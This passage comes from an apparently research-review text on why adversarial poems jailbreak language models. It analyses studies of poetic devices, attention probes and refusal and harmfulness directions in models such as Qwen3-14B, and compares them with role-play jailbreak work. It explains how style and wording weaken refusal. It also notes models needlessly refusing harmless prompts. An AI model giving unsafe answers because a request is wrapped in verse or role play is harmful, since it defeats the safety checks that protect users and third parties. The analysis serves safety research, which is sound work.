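Bisconti and colleagues suggested that condensed metaphors, rhythm and unusual narrative framing together disrupt a model's safety training. To find out which devices matter, Sorokoletova and colleagues sorted poetic devices into three levels, drawing on the literary theorist Yury Lotman. The first covers sound, vocabulary and syntax, the second covers rhyme, meter and stanza form, and the third covers imagery. They took 30 pairs of prompts in which the poem had received an unsafe answer and the prose a safe one. They removed each device from the poems and added it to the prose to see whether the answers changed.

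On average, adding a single device changed about 16% of the safety labels, or roughly 5 out of 30, and removing one changed about as many. Removing rhyme made five of the unsafe answers safe, while adding it worked mainly by displacing explicit vocabulary. No single device was necessary or sufficient. With only 30 pairs, a count of 5 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%, so the experiment can't rank the devices.

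The 16% may also overstate the effect of the devices. The researchers chose poems that had worked and prose that had not, and some of these were probably close calls, so almost any rewording would reverse the result for a few texts in both groups. A proper control would reword the same texts and keep every device in place. The closest test in the study swapped fairly neutral words between poems and prose, which did not consistently change the answers, whereas swapping harmful terms did.

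Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that stylistic irregularities accumulate until the model no longer refuses. In their main example, a poem still got harmful answers after they removed several stylistic devices, and the model refused only when almost none were left. Cutting back the poem's purely figurative passages did not restore the refusal. This is slight evidence, from a single poem, against the idea that figurative language dilutes the harm. The researchers give no success rates for combinations of devices, so accumulation is plausible but not well tested.

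### How attention becomes 72 numbers

The second part of the study is about attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. As the model writes a new token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights from one head add up to 1. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so every token of an answer has 1,600 sets of weights.

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the weights for the first 50 tokens of each answer and reduced them in four steps:

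1. For each token of the prompt, in each layer, they kept only the largest weight that any of the 40 heads gave it.
2. They divided the 50 tokens of the answer into three phases of 16 or 17 tokens.
3. They divided the layers into four groups: the first layer, the next four, the next two, and the remaining 33. Layers in the same group had shown similar attention patterns on the 20 hand-matched pairs.
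4. They sorted the tokens of the prompt into six kinds and averaged the weights within each kind.

Combining three phases, four layer groups and six kinds of token gives 72 numbers for each prompt. The table shows how the six kinds apply to the sponge-cake stanza from the beginning of this reference.

| Kind of token | Example in the stanza |
|---|---|
| Figurative | "golden rounds" |
| Request (harmful, in the study) | "how to build it I would like to know" |
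| Setup | "I have the flour, the oven" |
| Technical | None, though a term such as "emulsify" would count |
| Function word | "the", "on", "with" |
| Punctuation | Commas, the colon and line breaks |

Suppose that, for one token of the answer, three heads in one layer give the word "rounds" weights of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03, and the largest weight for "golden" is 0.06. The first step keeps the largest weight for each word, 0.10 and 0.06. Their average, 0.08, is the layer's figurative score for that token. Averaging these scores over the layers in a group and the tokens in a phase gives one of the 72 numbers.

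### What the numbers predict

The researchers trained three probes on these numbers, one to tell verse from prose and two to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They put each poem and its prose original either both in the training data or both in the test data, so the first probe was never tested on a request after being trained on its other form.

| What the probe predicted | Prompts | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Accuracy from guessing (%) |
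|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verse or prose | All | 98.5 | 0.997 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Prose | 67.3 | 0.709 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Verse | 65.8 | 0.722 | 53 |

Guessing "safe" every time would be right for 53% of the verse set, because 637 of the 1,200 poems received safe answers. The researchers balanced safe and unsafe answers in the prose set. More flexible classifiers predicted safety no better than the simple probes, with accuracies between 60% and 67%, so the simple probes probably did not miss a complicated pattern in the same numbers.

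Part of the 98.5% may come from length. The attention weights from each head add up to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less for each token on average. In a prompt of 50 tokens the average weight is at most 0.02, but in one of 165 tokens, 3.3 times as long, it is at most about 0.006. Averaging within each kind of token doesn't remove this difference, and keeping only the largest weight probably doesn't either. The most useful features for telling the two forms apart were attention to punctuation and to function words, both of which pointed to prose. We would expect this if prose has fewer punctuation marks and function words to share the attention. Comparison with a probe that used only the number of tokens would show how much the attention patterns add.

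The poems formed a tight cluster, while the prose prompts spread over a much larger area. Sorokoletova and colleagues see this as a sign that verse produces its own pattern of attention. But one language model wrote all the poems from a few examples, and poems by several human poets might have formed a looser cluster.

The low accuracy for safety is also hard to interpret. The attention weights come from the answer itself, when the model was usually already refusing or complying, and a reader could often tell which from the first sentence. If a classifier using the 72 numbers still gets about a third of the cases wrong, the numbers must leave out much of what the model was doing. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* used probes on the activations themselves, across 10,800 attempts with 35 kinds of attack. The probes predicted success with high accuracy for kinds of attack included in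 the training data, but they did not transfer well to other kinds. A probe trained on role-play attacks, for example, might not work on poems.

### Can attention explain a refusal?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does, and Sorokoletova and colleagues summarize both sides. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed only weakly with another measure of how much each word affected the output, and that quite different weights could lead to the same prediction. For example, if the kitchen assistant would decline a hazelnut torte whether it attended mainly to "hazelnut" or mainly to "torte", its attention to "hazelnut" would be a poor explanation of why it declined.

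Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the alternative weights should resemble ones a model might realistically produce. With that restriction, they found that attention did carry some explanatory information. This dispute matters mainly for the claim that differences in attention led to unsafe answers, since the claim that Qwen processes the poems and the prose differently requires only that the weights differ. To show that attention affected the answers, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the answers changed too, but Sorokoletova and colleagues changed only the texts.

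The researchers infer from the weak safety probes that the decision to refuse depends mostly on other parts of the model. That may be right, but pooling the heads could also have hidden a few that matter a lot, because keeping the largest weight from 40 heads would make changes in a few of them hard to see. The researchers cite work that traced safety behavior to a small subset of heads. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a similar finding in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer with outputs recorded under a less elaborate role-play prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers by 56 percentage points.

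Averaging layers together could hide just as much. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked the harmfulness signal layer by layer in four model families, including Qwen3-8B. In its main example, a Llama model, the signal was near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and was strong at the end. In Qwen3-14B, nearly all of a similar rise would probably fall within the 33 layers that Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged together.

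The study covers only the first 50 tokens of each answer from one model with its reasoning mode switched off. Because adversarial poems work on many models, Sorokoletova and colleagues think the mechanism is likely to be shared, but models could fail on the same poem for different reasons.

### What this means for the four explanations

The format probe rules out the simple explanation that the model doesn't detect anything unusual in the prompt. Even if length accounts for much of the 98.5%, Qwen's attention clearly differs between the two kinds of prompt. However, none of the four explanations depends on the model failing to detect the form, and the cultural-license explanation requires the model to detect it.

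The surface-cue explanation has the most support, mainly from the experiment with harmful terms. New evidence about vocabulary in prose also fits it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how far each word in a model's vocabulary moves the refusal signal. In all eight models they tested, inserting a high-scoring word made refusal more likely, and adding one to the end of a harmless prompt was enough to make a model decline it. Replacing high-scoring words with synonyms made the models answer both harmful and harmless prompts more often. Word choice can therefore affect refusal without metaphor or much change in meaning.

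Models respond to more than single words. In the vocabulary experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, harm had more than twice as much weight as alarming words in a statistical model of refusals (5.12 against 2.20). The refusal direction was also closer to the direction for harm (cosine 0.34) than to the direction for alarming words (cosine 0.13).

Mismatched generalization also fits the results. A model that processes verse differently might well fail to apply what it learned from refusing harmful requests in prose. But a simple version of this explanation predicts that the poems least like prose will receive the most unsafe answers. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that the attention measurements that distinguished verse from prose were largely different from those that predicted an unsafe answer. This counts against the simple version if attention is a good measure of how unfamiliar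 a text is to the model, which nobody has shown. The study also includes no information about Qwen's safety data.

The study can't show whether metaphor makes harm harder for the model to detect. All 2,397 prompts were harmful, so the researchers had no harmless prompts to use in training a probe for harm. Their safety probes predicted the model's behavior, which doesn't show whether the model detected the harm. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it states that the attention patterns it reports are "largely independent of harmful-content detection."

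In the verse safety probe, more attention to figurative language predicted a safe answer to a poem but an unsafe answer to prose. If metaphors worked by drawing attention away from the harm, we would expect the opposite for poems. Perhaps the model has to attend to a metaphor to work out what it stands for, and is more likely to refuse when it does. These effects were small, though, and a figurative phrase can also contain the harmful request, in which case its tokens count as both figurative and harmful.

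The cultural license explanation also remains unresolved. Qwen's attention pattern shows at most that the model processes poems differently, not that it permits more in them. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a direction that represents a "poetic processing mode" and weakening it, much as in the earlier test of cultural license.

### Harmfulness and refusal signals in literary requests

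To test the predictions set out earlier, researchers would need to measure both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal for harmful requests written as poems. No published study appears to have done so. Chua and colleagues measured both signals only for non-literary rewording.

Ball and colleagues came fairly close to measuring how verse changes a model's internal response to a harmful request, but in their "poems" attack the harmful question stays in plain prose. The question contains no metaphor to decode, and the writing tasks around it could have caused the drop in the harmfulness signal.

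Their other experiments help show how much such a drop might matter. For each kind of attack, they computed the average change it made to the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other attacks that had succeeded. When they subtracted the change made by the "poems" attack, at most 4% of those other attacks still succeeded in the four main models, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random change. So this writing-task attack seems to share something with attacks that looked quite different.

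They then repeated the test after removing the part of each change along the harmfulness direction. The share of all attacks that still succeeded rose from about 2% or less to between 30% and 48% in three of the models, but only from 5% to 7% in MPT 7B. In those three models, lowering the harmfulness signal was evidently an important part of what the attacks had in common, though not all of it. The weakness described earlier still applies, since the measured signal may partly reflect the decision to refuse.

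### The closest comparison: role play

Chowdhury and colleagues provide a better template for the missing measurement, though they studied role play rather than verse. They used four open models, including Qwen3-14B. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and requested type of output, then placed both inside the same role-play text. Averaged over four such texts, refusal rates fell from 41–99% to 0–10%.

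Their main measure compares the gap between harmful and harmless requests with and without the role play. If H is the average projection of a set of requests, it amounts to

$$\text{share of the gap kept} = \frac{H(\text{harmful, in role play}) - H(\text{harmless, in role play})}{H(\text{harmful, plain}) - H(\text{harmless, plain})}$$

A value of 1 means the role play left the gap unchanged, and 0 means it removed the gap along that direction. The researchers calculated the measure over the tokens of the request to capture harmfulness, and separately over the tokens that introduce the model's reply to capture refusal.

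The table gives late-layer results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on requests that the models had refused when the wording was plain.

| Outcome under role play | Share kept at the request | Share kept where the reply begins |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | Not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

The models seem to have kept most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at the request itself, but little of it reached the point where the reply begins. If verse had the same effect, that would be evidence against the metaphor explanation, which predicts a smaller distinction at the request too.

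Some of the 0.75–0.80 may come from differences in wording between the harmful and harmless requests, which the role play left word for word the same. Those differences would make the activations at the request's tokens differ to some extent even if the model no longer represented the harm. A poem changes the words, so a high value for verse would be stronger evidence that the model still represented the harm.

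The contrast between the two rows is also modest. Even when the models still refused, they kept less than a third of the gap at the start of the reply, so most of the drop came with role play whether or not the model refused. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also left out a standard system message when they added the role play. Gemma showed the same pattern, with values of 0.80 and 0.11, and its prompts had no such message in either condition.

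The signal where the reply begins seems to affect what the model does. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the gap back at that point, the models refused up to 100% of the harmful requests that had got past them. But they built and tested this change on the same requests, so the figure is probably optimistic. In a later experiment on separate requests, reversing the effect of one part of the role play made the models refuse harmful requests more often, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma.

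They also tested three parts of the role-play text in all eight combinations, and two of the parts had much larger effects together than alone. Testing the claim that the effects of poetic devices accumulate requires this kind of design, because it can show whether a device such as rhyme or unusual syntax has a larger effect when other devices are present.

### Measuring the two signals in verse

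The same approach would work for poems, with four versions of each topic: harmful prose, harmless prose, harmful verse and harmless verse. The harmless verse is essential as a baseline. In the kitchen example, the request for a hazelnut torte had a nut projection of 7.0 in prose and 4.0 in rhyme. To tell whether rhyme made the nuts harder to detect, we would also need the projection of a rhymed request for something without nuts, such as a lemon torte.

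| Request | Projection if rhyme lowers every score | Projection if rhyme hides the nuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazelnut torte, prose | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Lemon torte, prose | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Hazelnut torte, rhyme | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lemon torte, rhyme | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Share of the gap kept | 1.00 | 0.29 |

In the first case, the assistant distinguishes the two tortes as well in rhyme as in prose, and only the baseline has moved. In the second, it has lost most of its ability to tell them apart in rhyme. Measuring only the hazelnut requests would give the same result in both cases.

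*EmoRSS* (2026) found that emotional wording shifts the refusal signal for harmless requests and causes some needless refusals. Reversing the shift lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests by 4.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Poems are often emotional, so their tone could cause part of any change in the signal. Fixed thresholds are also risky because style can shift the signal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a harm threshold set on one collection of prompts did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

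Grammar can affect the measurement as well. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* compared commands with statements and harmful subjects with harmless ones in nine models. Grammatical form had about eight times as large an effect as subject on the post's refusal direction. That direction came from contrasting phrases of refusal and agreement, while the standard one comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Changing the grammar also altered the whole sentence, while changing the subject altered only a word or two, which makes grammar's effect look larger when activations are averaged over all the tokens. Still, the harmful and harmless poems should end with the same kind of sentence.

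Researchers would also need to compute a harmfulness direction from poems, not just apply one from prose, because a direction from prose might miss harm that the model represents slightly differently in verse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem after harmless additional training had weakened refusal. At the last token before the reply, a probe from the original model recovered only 38% of the earlier separation between harmful and harmless requests, while a probe retrained on the altered model recovered 67%.

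*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) computes a separate harmfulness direction for each language from 260 harmful and 200 harmless training prompts. Applying the same method to verse would require a few hundred harmful poems and a few hundred harmless ones. If the direction computed from verse separated harmful poems from harmless ones and the direction computed from prose did not, the model would still represent the harm, but perhaps not in a form that triggers refusal.

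Such a direction could also pick up differences in vocabulary between the two sets of poems. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a useful check from its withdrawn attempt to measure harm in encoded prompts. An ordinary statistical test suggested the probe worked on 14 encodings, but only two passed a comparison with text the model could not decode. For poems, researchers could shuffle the words until the request no longer made sense. If the harmfulness signal stayed as high, it would reflect the words rather than the model's understanding of the request.

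Comparing the poem with prose of the same length would also show how much of any change comes from the extra text, and comparing it with literal verse, which keeps the plain words, would show how much comes from metaphor. The measurements should cover every layer at the end of the request, just before the reply and during the reply.

Sorokoletova and colleagues already have much of the material for this test. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 563 of their poems and safe answers to 637, which is enough to check whether either signal was weaker when the model answered unsafely. They are in the best position to run the test because they have not released the poems as a ready-made set. They would mainly need to add the harmless poems.
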